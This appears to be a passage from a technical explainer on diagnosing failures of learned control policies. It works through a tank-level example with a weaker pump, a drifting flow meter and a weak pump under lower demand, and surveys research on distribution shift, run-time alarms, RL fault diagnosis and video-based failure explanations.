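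A policy can produce a shift even when nothing in the plant has changed. Suppose a policy learned by imitating the careful crew, whose recordings never go below 190 cm, and the network happens to give 4.9 volts at every level below that. A brief surge in demand takes the level to 189 cm. When the surge ends, demand is 10 litres per minute but the pump delivers only 9.8, so the tank loses 0.2 litres per minute and each new observation is further from the recordings than the last.

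In the worst case, a policy's first error makes all its later actions wrong, so an earlier error spoils more of the run. If the policy makes an error with probability ε at each step while conditions are familiar, the expected number of wrong actions over T steps is about ε × T²/2, as long as ε × T is small. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, that is about 5 wrong actions. A policy that recovered immediately from each error would average 0.1.

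The tank's policy does much better than this worst case because it adds 0.05 volts for every centimetre the level is short, which pushes the level back up. Compounding errors become dangerous where the policy's corrections are weak, late or in the wrong direction, and engineers have the least evidence about those corrections outside the training range. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists both compounding errors and distribution shift among the things that undermine robots in use.

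### Tests with changed machines and processes

Xu and Tran tested the effect of a shift in a machine's response. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a small network to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart. One copy learned in a detailed simulation of their laboratory rig and the other in a simplified version that left out friction. Both worked in simulation. The copy trained without friction even balanced the pendulum in the detailed simulation, although the cart swung slightly past its 0.2-metre limit. Xu and Tran then recorded five runs of each copy on the real rig, where the copy trained without friction failed and the other coped with disturbances and small mismatches. A plant that used the detailed simulation as its acceptance test would have seen only the slight overshoot as a warning.

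Published tests on chemical processes are fewer and mostly simulated. The one closest to the example tank is *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025), which simulates two tanks in series and controls the level in the lower one. The test adds noise, two short flow shocks and a lasting disturbance that imitates a sudden change in a valve. Its method settled faster than the alternatives and left a smaller steady error. But the learning adjusts a PID controller, so the test is weak evidence about a policy that sets the pump voltage by itself. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a stirred-tank reactor. It acknowledges that a policy trained on a model may perform less well on the real process and proposes to continue training on plant data. That might fix Case A, but it changes the weights that an investigator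 may later need.

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) has clearer numbers from a different setting, the allocation of computing capacity. Its controllers trained on one randomly varying workload and then ran on five others. A controller trained with PPO, a common algorithm, never broke the service target on the constant, periodic and steadily rising workloads. On the two with sudden peaks, it averaged 13.7 and 19.1 violations. A second algorithm, SAC, averaged 8.1 violations on one of those two workloads but used more capacity. According to the paper, a well-tuned rule based on processor use avoids this problem because it does not train on any workload. But someone still had to tune the rule, and that tuning could also be wrong for a very different workload.

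A common defence is *domain randomisation*, or varying the simulator during training. *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025), for instance, varies the starting conditions and reaction rates of a simulated bioprocess. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), this can help when the real system lies within or near the variations used in training, but it guarantees nothing beyond them, and too much variation can make a policy overcautious or imprecise.

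The tank's policy receives only the level, the setpoint and the demand, and when a new pump starts, none of these depends on k. Training on many pumps would therefore produce a policy that compromises between them. To adapt to each pump, the policy would need a memory of recent voltages and how they affected the level.

### How sensitive robot policies are

Researchers have measured the effect of shifts most thoroughly on robot arms. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action (VLA) models on simulated household tasks from an existing benchmark, LIBERO, changing one condition at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the positions of the objects, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the image quality. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models.

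| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
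| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The last four models score almost the same on the unchanged tasks, so a buyer who compared only those scores would not know that after a camera move, one succeeds in 60 percent of cases and another in 4 percent. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for a camera turned by 2 to 10 degrees. But they also moved cameras to twice their distance or up to 75 degrees around the scene, which few factories would do without testing the robot again.

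Some of the models' apparent robustness seems to come from ignoring information the task depends on. The models coped fairly well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. They then shifted the goal by asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The robot usually still went for the soup, so success fell almost to zero. Several models also tolerated extra objects on the table but failed when the target had moved, which suggests that they had learned positions.

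Two changes together did more harm than their separate results would predict. This matters for plants, where a new pump may arrive in the same week as hot weather or a new grade of feed. But none of the seven changes alters how the arm responds to a command, so the benchmark has no equivalent of Case A.

Broader training helped with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues continued training one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions. Its overall score on the changed tasks rose from about 68 to 80 percent. When the camera was moved, its score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but when the starting pose was changed, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. The new training data came from the same automated process as the test, so the gains may be smaller for kinds of change that the process does not produce.

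Newer models have narrowed the gap. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75 percent on the standard tasks and 80.03 percent on the 10,030 changed ones for a model with no extra training on the changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 and 87.8 percent. With a changed starting pose, it reports 96.2 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for π0. Changed viewpoints and large scene rearrangements remain a weakness.

### One failure with two apparent causes

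Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, studied the shift from real robots to simulation, which matters to any factory that wants to test a robot policy safely before using it. They ran Octo, an openly available model trained on recordings of real robots, in a simulator on tasks such as "touch the red object". Although the tabletop scenes resembled those in its training data, neither the small nor the base version solved any task. Changing the camera angle, background or instructions did not help.

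The researchers then kept Octo's main network frozen and trained a new output stage to turn its internal signals into movements. They tried about 50 set-ups, each planned for two million training steps, and none produced a controller that could do even the simplified tasks. For comparison, they gave the same kind of output stage the true distance to the target instead of Octo's signals, and the best controllers succeeded every time after 80,000 steps. This showed that the training program worked, so the problem was most likely in Octo's signals.

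Kube and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that most influence a network's output. In the simulator, heatmaps from the base version's image-processing layers mostly highlighted irrelevant parts of the scene. Those from the small version highlighted the objects and the gripper but did not change when the instruction did. The two versions therefore seem to have failed the same tasks for different reasons. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye and found occasional outliers, so this explanation is a reasonable lead for further tests but not yet a diagnosis.

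### What a run-time alarm computes

An alarm that runs alongside the policy can at least give early notice of a shift. In a simulated walking robot, *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) found a change in the robot's dynamics easier to detect than to adapt to. Many alarms measure how far the present observation is from the training data. For the tank, suppose that in training the level averaged 200 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and that demand averaged 10 litres per minute with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the two varied independently, a suitable distance is

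D = √( ((level − 200)/5)² + ((demand reading − 10)/2.5)² )

This is a simple form of the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures deviations in units of their normal spread. With the threshold at 3, the alarm in Case A sounds when the level has fallen 15 cm, about 46 minutes after the new pump starts and well before the ordinary low alarm.

Unfamiliar conditions do not always lead to failure. If the crew restarts the tank at 160 cm after cleaning, D is 8, but the policy may still fill the tank without trouble. It is worse when D is low during a failure. If the level sensor reads 25 cm too high, the policy settles at a reading of 200 cm, with a demand of 10 and the pump at 5 volts. D is then 0, although the real level is 175 cm.

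*SAFE* (2025) describes an alarm for VLA policies that learns from failures as well as successes. It uses the policy's *activations*, the numbers that its layers produce while it runs. In one version, a small additional network g converts the final layer's activations at each moment, e₁, e₂ and so on, into a number, and a function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

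s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones. It requires only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. The alarm threshold varies with time and is based on the scores of successful runs. Engineers choose the share of successful runs that may set off a false alarm, say 5 percent. That limit is guaranteed only if new runs are statistically like the ones used to set the threshold, which may not be true after a distribution shift.

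The paper measures how often a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50 percent. On tasks that the alarm had not trained on, this version of *SAFE* averaged 78.0 percent across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, compared with 73.9 for the best distance-based method. In one combination, the Mahalanobis distance fell from 88.4 percent on familiar tasks to 52.8 on new ones, which is close to guessing.

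Even a perfectly accurate score of this kind would show only that something is wrong. In the real-robot tests, the score crossed the threshold both when a policy froze and when an object slipped from the gripper. Agia uses separate monitors for erratic movements and for stalled progress, so the technician at least learns the type of failure. Some newer alarms use internal features that researchers have named, which may give a better clue to the cause.

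For the tank, D settles at 5.0 in Case A and 5.1 in Case B. Combining the readings into one number discards the most useful difference between the cases, which is that the flow meter reads 10 in one and 7.5 in the other. The technician still needs tests to decide whether to inspect the pump or the meter.

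## Why the trace stops at the network

In Case A, the replacement pump delivers 1.6 litres per minute per volt, as its data sheet specifies, and the tank settles at 175 cm with the low alarm sounding. A technician can ask the same six questions about this tank as about the tank with the worn pump. A dipstick confirms the level. A meter on the pump's terminals reads 6.25 volts, matching the display. A second flow meter also shows the process drawing 10 litres per minute, and the floor is dry. The pump fills a 10-litre bucket in 60 seconds, which is right for this pump at that voltage.

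The remaining question is whether the controller computes the right voltage. The technician could check this by hand for a PI controller, but not for a learned policy. A reader who knows the policy's formula gets 10/2 + 0.05 × 25 = 6.25 volts, exactly what the pump receives. So no branch of the trace shows a fault, even though the alarm is still sounding.

### The argument and its premises

The reasons for this result form a short argument:

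1. A backward trace ends at a component that departs from its specification.
2. A frozen policy computes exactly what it computed when the plant accepted it.
3. The policy's behaviour comes from many weights acting together, and nobody has a statement of correct behaviour for any one of them.
4. The cause is a mismatch between the plant and the training range, so it sits in no single part.

If all four are true, the trace either finds nothing or stops at the network as a whole.

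The first premise follows because a trace needs a statement of correct behaviour for each component. Once the plant's records include the new pump's data sheet, every component in Case A matches its statement, and Reiter's method returns the empty set. If the records still give k as 2, the trace ends at the pump, and the technician may order another of the same model. An ordinary trace can reach the faulty meter in Case B, so the argument covers only failures without a fault.

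The second premise is that the function stays the same even when its outputs look different. Some policies, like the one in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), have a memory of earlier steps and can respond differently to the same reading depending on what came before. The premise still holds for them if the contents of the memory count as part of the input.

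Aviation engineers have encountered the third premise while certifying software. Their standard, DO-178C, requires links in both directions between each requirement and the code that implements it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a trained network has no low-level design to link to its requirements, because the training process and the weights replace source code and the requirements specify neither. The missing links are a problem for any network. The paper's other objection, that networks are not deterministic, doesn't apply to the tank's frozen policy, which always gives the same voltage for the same readings.

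Looking at the numbers inside the network doesn't supply those links. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) attribute this to superposition, in which each number in a layer mixes parts of many quantities, in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Language models have not solved the problem by reading the weights either. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), language models examined small image-recognition networks and reported that they had looked closely at the first and last layers but had not followed signals through most of the middle. One model mistook a satellite-image network for an animal classifier and labelled its output for trees "frog". This evidence is indirect, since it relies on the models' own reports and nobody asked them to compute an output step by step.

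Software tools that locate faults in neural networks are mostly useful to a developer whose training program contains a mistake, and the tank's training program had none. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) describes one tool that returns a list of suspect training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of training rounds, and others that name a layer. Some of the tools' messages give no guidance on what to change. According to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), a wrong output does not necessarily indicate a fault, and a search for one has to cover the whole training pipeline. A technician on site normally can't see that pipeline.

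The easiest way to check the fourth premise is to ask what would stop the failure. In Case A, changing either the pump or the policy would be enough.

Road-vehicle engineers have a category for such failures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where the specification or the performance of a system falls short. Its 2019 forerunner, of the same title, excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, a separate series of standards. Engineers who use it alongside ISO 26262 therefore have to look for dangerous situations in which every part works. Case A fits this category because the specification did not cover a weaker pump.

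### Could the whole network count as one component?

When a pressure transmitter fails, technicians replace it rather than trace the fault into its circuit board. They could treat a network the same way, and aviation regulators already take a similar view. The *MLEAP Final Report*, from a project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), shows a development process for the AI component running alongside the usual process for other components, under one safety assessment.

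Replacing a transmitter works because the spare doesn't have the worn part, but a spare copy of the tank's policy has the same weights and so gives the same 6.25 volts.

Treating the network as one component also requires a specification for it, such as a property that engineers can prove mathematically. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how researchers verified a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, against exact safety properties. It warns that the computation requires full access to the weights and becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. The tank's network has only 128 units in its inner layers, so its size would not be an obstacle. An engineer could try to prove that whenever the level is at or below the setpoint, the voltage is at least half the demand reading. The policy has this property in Case A, but the tank still settles at 175 cm because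 half the demand is enough only if k is 2.

A more useful specification would list the plant conditions that the policy suits, such as "k between 1.9 and 2.1". Aviation engineers call such a list an *operational design domain*. With one in the file, the trace in Case A can end with the finding that a pump with k = 1.6 is outside the policy's approved conditions. The objection is right to that extent, and a plant can ask for the list before it buys. But the list contains only the conditions that someone thought to include. Defining these domains for the system, the AI component and the network, and keeping the three traceable to one another, also remains a key challenge, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

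### Unreadable software and changing weights

A technician may also be unable to read ordinary control software, such as a twenty-year-old program whose author has retired. The failure in Case A does not require a network either. If an engineer entered the policy's formula in the distributed control system (DCS) by hand, with 2 as the pump setting, the tank would still settle at 175 cm.

The two controllers differ in how they can be repaired. The hand-entered controller has a setting for pump strength, and the technician can see that it is 2 while the data sheet gives 1.6. Changing it to 1.6 makes the controller give 10 ÷ 1.6 = 6.25 volts when the error is zero, which returns the level to 200 cm without changing the rest of the formula. The network has no such setting among its 4,481 weights, so the vendor would have to retrain it, which may change all the weights, and then test it again.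 Badly documented code may be just as opaque to the technician on the night shift, but a specialist with the source code has a better chance of understanding it because a person wrote each line for some purpose.

Some controllers keep learning, which makes the second premise false for them. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) describes a neural controller that adapts its layers to recover from faults. A technician who had saved copies of the weights could show that they had changed, but not that anything was wrong, because the weights are supposed to change. Diagnosis is still useful for a controller that adapts. According to the paper, if a monitoring system can estimate how severe a fault is, engineers can use the estimate to reduce the limits on the controller's error.

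Another approach leaves the policy frozen and adds a small corrective controller. The controller in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) acts only after performance has stayed poor for some time, and it improved a simulated running robot's performance under every type of fault tested. On the tank, a correction that restored the level would settle at an extra 1.25 volts in both Case A and Case B. Technicians could tell from its log when the trouble began, but not whether to check the pump or the meter.

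Producing a readable diagnosis can even make a controller worse at recovering from faults. The thruster-control policy in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* succeeded in 70.2 percent of runs with four simultaneous thruster failures, without sensors to report them. The success rate was 11 percentage points lower for a variant that also produced a fault estimate people could read.

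### Switching to the fallback controller

Technicians can learn a good deal without opening the network. The most obvious test is to switch the loop to the fallback controller and see whether the failure stops. Of Cases A and B on the tank, one involved a change in the pump and the other a change in the meter. The PI controller's running sum brings the level back to 200 cm in both cases, which makes the policy appear to be at fault.

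*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports a definition under which a policy contains a bug if another policy does better. By that definition, the fallback's success proves a bug in both cases. This compares the two controllers fairly but doesn't locate the cause of the failure. In Case B, replacing the policy would not fix the drifting flow meter.

The pump voltage on fallback provides no new information either, because only one voltage, d ÷ k, can balance the tank once the level is steady. The pump therefore settles at 6.25 volts in Case A and 5 volts in Case B under either controller.

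Technicians learn more from the test when the fallback doesn't help. If the level sensor reads 25 cm too high, both controllers hold the displayed level at 200 cm while the real level stays at 175 cm. A technician who takes a dipstick reading after the switch can then see that the instruments need checking.

The test is also slow. Suppose the PI controller in Case A takes over at the pump's present voltage and each centimetre of the tank holds 4 litres. With the gains given earlier, the level first reaches 200 cm after about 40 minutes, overshoots to about 212 cm and takes roughly five hours to settle within 1 cm of the setpoint. A technician with half an hour would see only that the level was rising.

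### Working from the log

Two other tests use only recorded data, so they don't disturb the plant. One replays the logged observations through a copy of the approved policy and compares its voltages with those in the log. In Case A, the copy receives a level of 175 cm and a demand of 10 and returns 6.25 volts, which matches the log. In Case B, it receives 175 cm and 7.5 and returns 5 volts, which also matches.

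A mismatch would be useful because it would mean that the plant had loaded the wrong file, the policy's computer had scaled an input wrongly, or something had altered the voltage before it reached the log. For example, suppose someone has installed a version for a stronger pump, with the formula u = 3d/8 + 0.05e. The tank again settles at 175 cm, this time at 5 volts with a demand reading of 10. Replaying the same observation through the approved copy gives 6.25 volts, which exposes the error.

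For this test, the plant needs a runnable copy of the policy and a log of the inputs it received, which may differ from the rounded or averaged values on a trend display. If the policy has a memory, the replay has to start where the run started. A match confirms only that the policy is behaving as it did at acceptance. The replay can't show where the level would have gone at a different voltage, because every later reading in the log depends on the voltages the pump received.

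The other test compares the log with the training range. The distance D is about 5 in both Case A and Case B, so it adds little to the low alarm.

Comparing two readings with each other works better. In training, the demand reading divided by the voltage was 2.0 whenever the level was steady at the setpoint. The ratio is 1.6 in Case A and 1.5 in Case B, so the relationship between pump and demand has changed. With m for the demand reading, as before, and the voltage equal to d ÷ k, the ratio is

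m/u = k × (m/d)

The first factor is the strength of the pump and the second is the accuracy of the meter. The log contains only their product.

Developers can also look for likely failures before they happen. *From Mystery to Mastery* presents RoboMD, which uses reinforcement learning to find and rank the changed conditions in which a trained robot policy is likely to fail. A technician with such a ranking for the plant's own policy would know which conditions to check first. The published tests are on robot manipulation.

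### Case C: the same readings from another cause

**Case C: a weak pump and a lower demand.** The pump delivers 1.5 litres per minute per volt, the process draws 7.5 litres per minute, and the flow meter is accurate. The formula for the steady level gives

e = 20 × (7.5/1.5 − 7.5/2) = 25

The level is therefore 175 cm, the demand reading 7.5 and the voltage 3.75 + 1.25 = 5. These are the same settled readings as in Case B, where the pump is healthy, the process draws 10 and the meter reads too low. Because the policy receives the same observation in both cases, it responds the same way, and no analysis of the network at that moment could distinguish them.

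An independent flow measurement distinguishes Case B from Case C. A portable meter on the process line would read 10 litres per minute in Case B and 7.5 in Case C. With the pump in manual at 5 volts, a 10-litre bucket would fill in 60 seconds in Case B and 80 in Case C.

The technician can use the tank to measure the flow. If the technician raises the setpoint by 10 cm, the policy adds half a volt. That brings in 1 extra litre per minute with the healthy pump and 0.75 with the weak one, so the level starts to rise at 15 cm an hour in Case B and about 11 in Case C. Demand has to stay steady during the test, because a drift of a quarter of a litre per minute would be as large as the difference between the pumps.

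The trends from before the tank settled may also help, because the level falls more slowly in Case C after a sudden change. If the changes took weeks, or the log doesn't go back far enough, the technician has only the settled readings.

### Substituting a sensor

A technician who suspects the flow meter can connect a second meter to the policy instead. In Case B, the policy then receives 10 instead of 7.5, and the level returns to 200 cm. In Case C, it still receives 7.5, and nothing changes.

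Typing in a plausible value looks like the same test, but it is much weaker evidence. If the technician enters the usual demand of 10 by hand, the level returns to 200 cm in Case B. It also does so in Case C, where the meter was right, because the false reading raises the policy's voltage command by exactly the amount the weak pump needs. In Case A, a false reading of 12.5 would also restore the level. The crew would then have a tank at the right level, a wrong diagnosis and a policy that no longer responds to demand.

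Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) report the fullest published test of sensor substitution around a closed policy in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*. They simulated a four-legged walking robot, Go2, controlled by a frozen policy whose internals their method did not use. They gave its sensors faults such as offsets, stuck readings and drift. A constant error of 0.3 radians per second in one gyroscope reading stopped the robot from walking in all 16 runs.

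The method first fits a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy's outputs. The surrogate predicts each joint movement as a regular gait plus a correction, and each correction is mainly a sum of contributions from 57 inputs. During a failure, the method finds corrections that are more than two standard deviations from their healthy value at the same point in the stride. It then adds up how much each sensor's contributions pushed those corrections in the abnormal direction. The sensor with the highest total is the suspected cause, and the method either replaces its reading with the healthy average for that point in the stride or estimates a constant error and subtracts it. The frozen policy still chooses every movement, using the adjusted reading.

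The method identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 faults. Without repair, the robot walked in 259 of 640 runs. It walked in 429 when the repair was based on diagnoses from earlier faulty runs, and in 451 when the repair used the true faulty sensor. When the method had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault during the run, the robot walked in 382. The method had no false triggers in 64 healthy runs. An alarm that counted unusual readings never went off.

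Ziegler and colleagues built a second surrogate from boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method. It imitated the policy about as well as the first but identified the right sensor for only 5 of the 37 faults. A plant therefore shouldn't accept a surrogate as a diagnostic tool just because its predictions match the policy's.

The results come from one policy in simulation, and the researchers chose 10 of the 37 faults after seeing how an early version of the method performed. The method also relies on the repeating stride, which a tank doesn't have. It ranks only sensors, so in Case A it could at best find nothing, and a repair that happened to work might make a healthy meter look faulty, as the typed-in value does in Case C.

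### Causes against tests

The table adds three other causes that leave the real level at 175 cm. The readings are from after the tank has settled, and the bucket test always uses 5 volts.

| Cause | Real level on PI fallback | Replay through the approved policy | Demand reading ÷ voltage | Second flow meter | Time to fill a 10-litre bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: smaller pump | 200 cm | Matches | 1.6 | Agrees at 10 | 75 s |
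| Leak of 2.5 litres per minute | 200 cm | Matches | 1.6 | Agrees at 10 | 60 s |
| B: drifting flow meter | 200 cm | Matches | 1.5 | Reads 10, not 7.5 | 60 s |
| C: weak pump, lower demand | 200 cm | Matches | 1.5 | Agrees at 7.5 | 80 s |
| Level sensor reads 25 cm high | 175 cm | Matches | 2.0 | Agrees at 10 | 60 s |
| Wrong policy file | 200 cm | Differs: 6.25 V, not 5 V | 2.0 | Agrees at 10 | 60 s |

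Each row has a different combination of results, though no single column identifies every cause. The fallback column, which plants are likely to fill in first, has the same result in five of the six rows. The replay distinguishes the wrong file from every other cause, and the two flow measurements help most in telling the other causes apart. Real plants have more causes than the table lists, and two of them can occur together.

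### What probing a live plant risks

The bucket test diverts the pump's water from a tank that is already low. In Case A, the process draws 12.5 litres during the 75-second test, and the level falls by about 3 cm. If an interlock shuts down the downstream process at 172 cm, the test could trip that interlock.

Switching controllers can itself disturb the process. A 12 cm overshoot is harmless in a water tank with room to spare, but a similar swing in a distillation column could spoil hours of product.

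Giving the network a substitute reading or a new setpoint is risky because nobody on site can predict how it will respond. For example, a setpoint of 210 cm may lie outside the training range, and the network might do something other than add half a volt.

Testing can also destroy evidence. Once the fallback controller is running, the policy no longer produces the behaviour under investigation, and a continually learning policy may change during the test. The technician should therefore save the log and the policy version first, then run the replay and compare the readings. Next, the technician should use the portable meter, which disturbs nothing, and leave the bucket, setpoint and fallback tests until last. If the level is close to a dangerous limit, the technician should switch to the fallback first. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is working on diagnostic assistants that consider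 the cost of each diagnostic action when choosing the next one.

### The RL Diagnosis problem

Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, adapt consistency-based diagnosis to machines that follow a learned policy. They call the task *RL Diagnosis*, or RLDX. It starts from a policy π, a simulator χ, a series of observations Obs = (o₁, …, oₙ) and a threshold T between 0 and 1. A *consistency function* returns a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the observations came from π controlling a machine that behaves like χ. There is something to diagnose when

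consistent(Obs, π, χ) ≤ T

The solution is a diagnosis that explains the observations and identifies the root cause. A consistency of 0 means the observations could not have arisen this way, so if the policy was in control, at least one action must have failed.

The definition leaves the choice of consistency function open. For the tank, the function could be the share of the log in which the level is within 1 cm of the simulator's prediction. In Case A, the simulator still has k = 2 and predicts a constant 200 cm. The real level is more than 1 cm lower after two minutes, so the consistency over the first 80 minutes is about 0.03. With T = 0.5, this counts as an RLDX problem.

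The detail in a diagnosis depends on what is known about faults. Under a *weak fault model*, the program has only a description of how healthy actions behave, so it can identify an action as abnormal but not describe what went wrong. Under a *strong fault model*, it has a description of each possible fault and searches for one that fits. The components being diagnosed are the actions. Engineers can treat every action in every state as a separate component, or group all actions of one type, which gives a coarser diagnosis.

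An earlier paper, *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2024), illustrates both versions with a simulated car in a valley that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The healthy run has ten steps: right three times, no action twice, left three times and right twice. In the faulty run, every "left" command does nothing. The observer knows the car's state only at the start and after steps 5, 7 and 10.

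The weak version simulates the healthy run and compares it with the observed states. They match at step 5 and differ at step 7, so the program returns steps 5, 6 and 7 as possible times for the first failure, although the paper's proof excludes step 5. The strong version simulates three candidate faults. "Right does nothing" stops matching the observed states at step 5 and "left becomes right" stops matching at step 7, which leaves the correct answer, "left does nothing".

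Natan and colleagues prove that the strong version returns every candidate fault that fits the observations and no others. Their experiments on four simulated tasks measured running time, which grew in proportion to the number of candidate faults. The method requires a policy without randomness, a single fault that is present throughout, and a list of candidates that includes the true fault.

The 2026 definition allows for random policies and machines, faults that come and go, and missing observations. Its benchmark has seven simulated tasks from Gymnasium, a public collection: Acrobot, CartPole, MountainCar, Taxi, FrozenLake, Breakout and Pong. None of them resembles a process plant. A program creates faults by replacing the policy's chosen action with another, either always or with a set probability at each step. Each task has ten kinds of fault, except CartPole, which has three because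 the policy can only push left or right. The package contains 3,000 runs for CartPole and 10,000 for the other six tasks, with each run lasting up to 200 steps. The benchmark supplies test cases for future methods but does not yet show how well any method does on them.

On the tank, the strong version would do well in Case A if its list of faults included "the pump acts on only 80 percent of the voltage". With k = 2 in the simulator, this fault reproduces the whole fall to 175 cm. It directs the technician to the pump, but it wrongly describes a healthy pump of a different size as a failed action.

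The same approach can give the wrong diagnosis in Case B, because it assumes that actions fail and that the readings are correct. A fault that removes 1.25 volts from every command would reproduce the log exactly, even while the level is falling. The diagnosis would then be lost voltage, when the real cause is the flow meter. A technician could show that this diagnosis is wrong by putting a voltmeter on the pump's terminals.

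RLDX also needs a simulator that still matches the plant. In Case A, failing pump actions and an outdated simulator could each explain the same discrepancy, and the consistency function can't distinguish between them. Natan and colleagues suggest future research on removing the need for a given policy and simulator.

Simulators can also be wrong from the start. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) lists mistyped constants, missing terms in the equations and observations in the wrong order. The paper's method checks physical relationships that must always hold. In the tank, for example, the change in stored water must equal inflow minus outflow. The method then fits one physical constant at a time to find which is wrong. Without measurement noise, it found the broken relationship for all 15 introduced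 faults and identified the right constant in all seven cases where only one was wrong. It could show that a simulator violates its own stated physics, but it would reveal that k = 2 is out of date only if someone supplied data from the new pump.

Another line of research examines the policy's decisions instead of the machine's actions. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) call a state *safe* if some policy could avoid disaster from there with certainty. A *bug* is a safe state from which the learned policy may still reach disaster. They call a decision a *fault* if it can take the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one. This defines "wrong decision" exactly without specifying what any weight should be. A successful fallback suggests a bug, but finding the fault requires searching the decisions that led to the failure.

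Suppose that disaster for the tank means a level below 180 cm, and that the pump accepts up to 10 volts. In Case A, 10 volts would bring in 16 litres per minute and raise the level from any point above 180 cm, so every state on the way down is safe. The only fault is therefore the last voltage before the level crosses 180 cm, about 80 minutes after the new pump started. The earlier voltages were too low for the same reason, but under the definition they are harmless because another controller could still have recovered.

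The search also needs a correct model. With k = 2, the simulated tank never leaves 200 cm, so the program finds nothing wrong. In experiments on planning and control problems, Jain and colleagues often found a safe alternative quickly, but proving that none existed was harder. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) adds a method that starts from an existing policy and changes as few decisions as possible.

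In Case A, with the right model for each approach, RLDX would identify the pump's response to its voltage, while the search for policy faults would identify the voltage itself. Either answer could lead to a repair, since a stronger pump and a higher voltage both refill the tank.

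## Written explanations made from recordings of the failure

The tests described so far produce readings and lists of candidates, which someone still has to interpret. Other programs use the recording of a failed run to write an explanation in ordinary sentences. Most published ones work on robot arms, where the recording is mainly video. They use a *vision-language model* (VLM), a network that takes images and a written question and returns text. The VLM is separate from the policy that moved the arm, and it normally receives only the recording.

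Suppose a robot has the instruction "put the bracket in the left tray". It grips the bracket near one end, the bracket swings loose on the way, and it lands on the table. There are at least three true answers to the question of why this run failed:

- **The event.** The bracket slipped out of the gripper six seconds into the run.
- **The earlier step.** The gripper had closed two centimetres away from the bracket's centre.
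- **The policy's reason.** The policy aimed at the place where brackets had lain in its training recordings, and this one lay elsewhere.

Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for deciding what to hold responsible for a failure. The video shows the slip, and may show the off-centre grip if a camera had a clear view, but it contains nothing about the training recordings.

### From video to text

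A minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 images, and the slip may occupy ten of them. A program therefore has to condense the recording before a model can reason about it. An early system, *REFLECT* (2023), gave a language model a summary of the robot's experience drawn from several kinds of sensor. Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub (2026), in *KITE*, describe a more recent way of condensing video, which works with an ordinary VLM and needs no extra training:

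1. **Choose the frames.** The program measures how much the picture moves from one frame to the next and keeps the frames where the movement peaks, up to a fixed number. If there are too few peaks, it adds evenly spaced frames.
2. **Describe each frame.** One network labels the objects and the gripper, and another estimates which of them are nearer to the camera. The program uses this to draw a rough map of the scene from above, with a circle for each object.
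3. **Compare neighbouring frames.** The program draws a box around the gripper and another around the nearest object. If the boxes overlap more than before and their centres are closer, it writes "gain", for contact gained. If the opposite happens it writes "loss", and otherwise "stable".
4. **Locate the failure.** The VLM receives the frames, the maps, a description of the robot and the notes on contact. It returns up to three frame numbers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.
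5. **Write the reason and a correction.** The VLM writes a short causal account that refers to particular frames. It then proposes one correction to the plan, such as picking the bracket up again, and one to the movement, such as closing the gripper further to the right.

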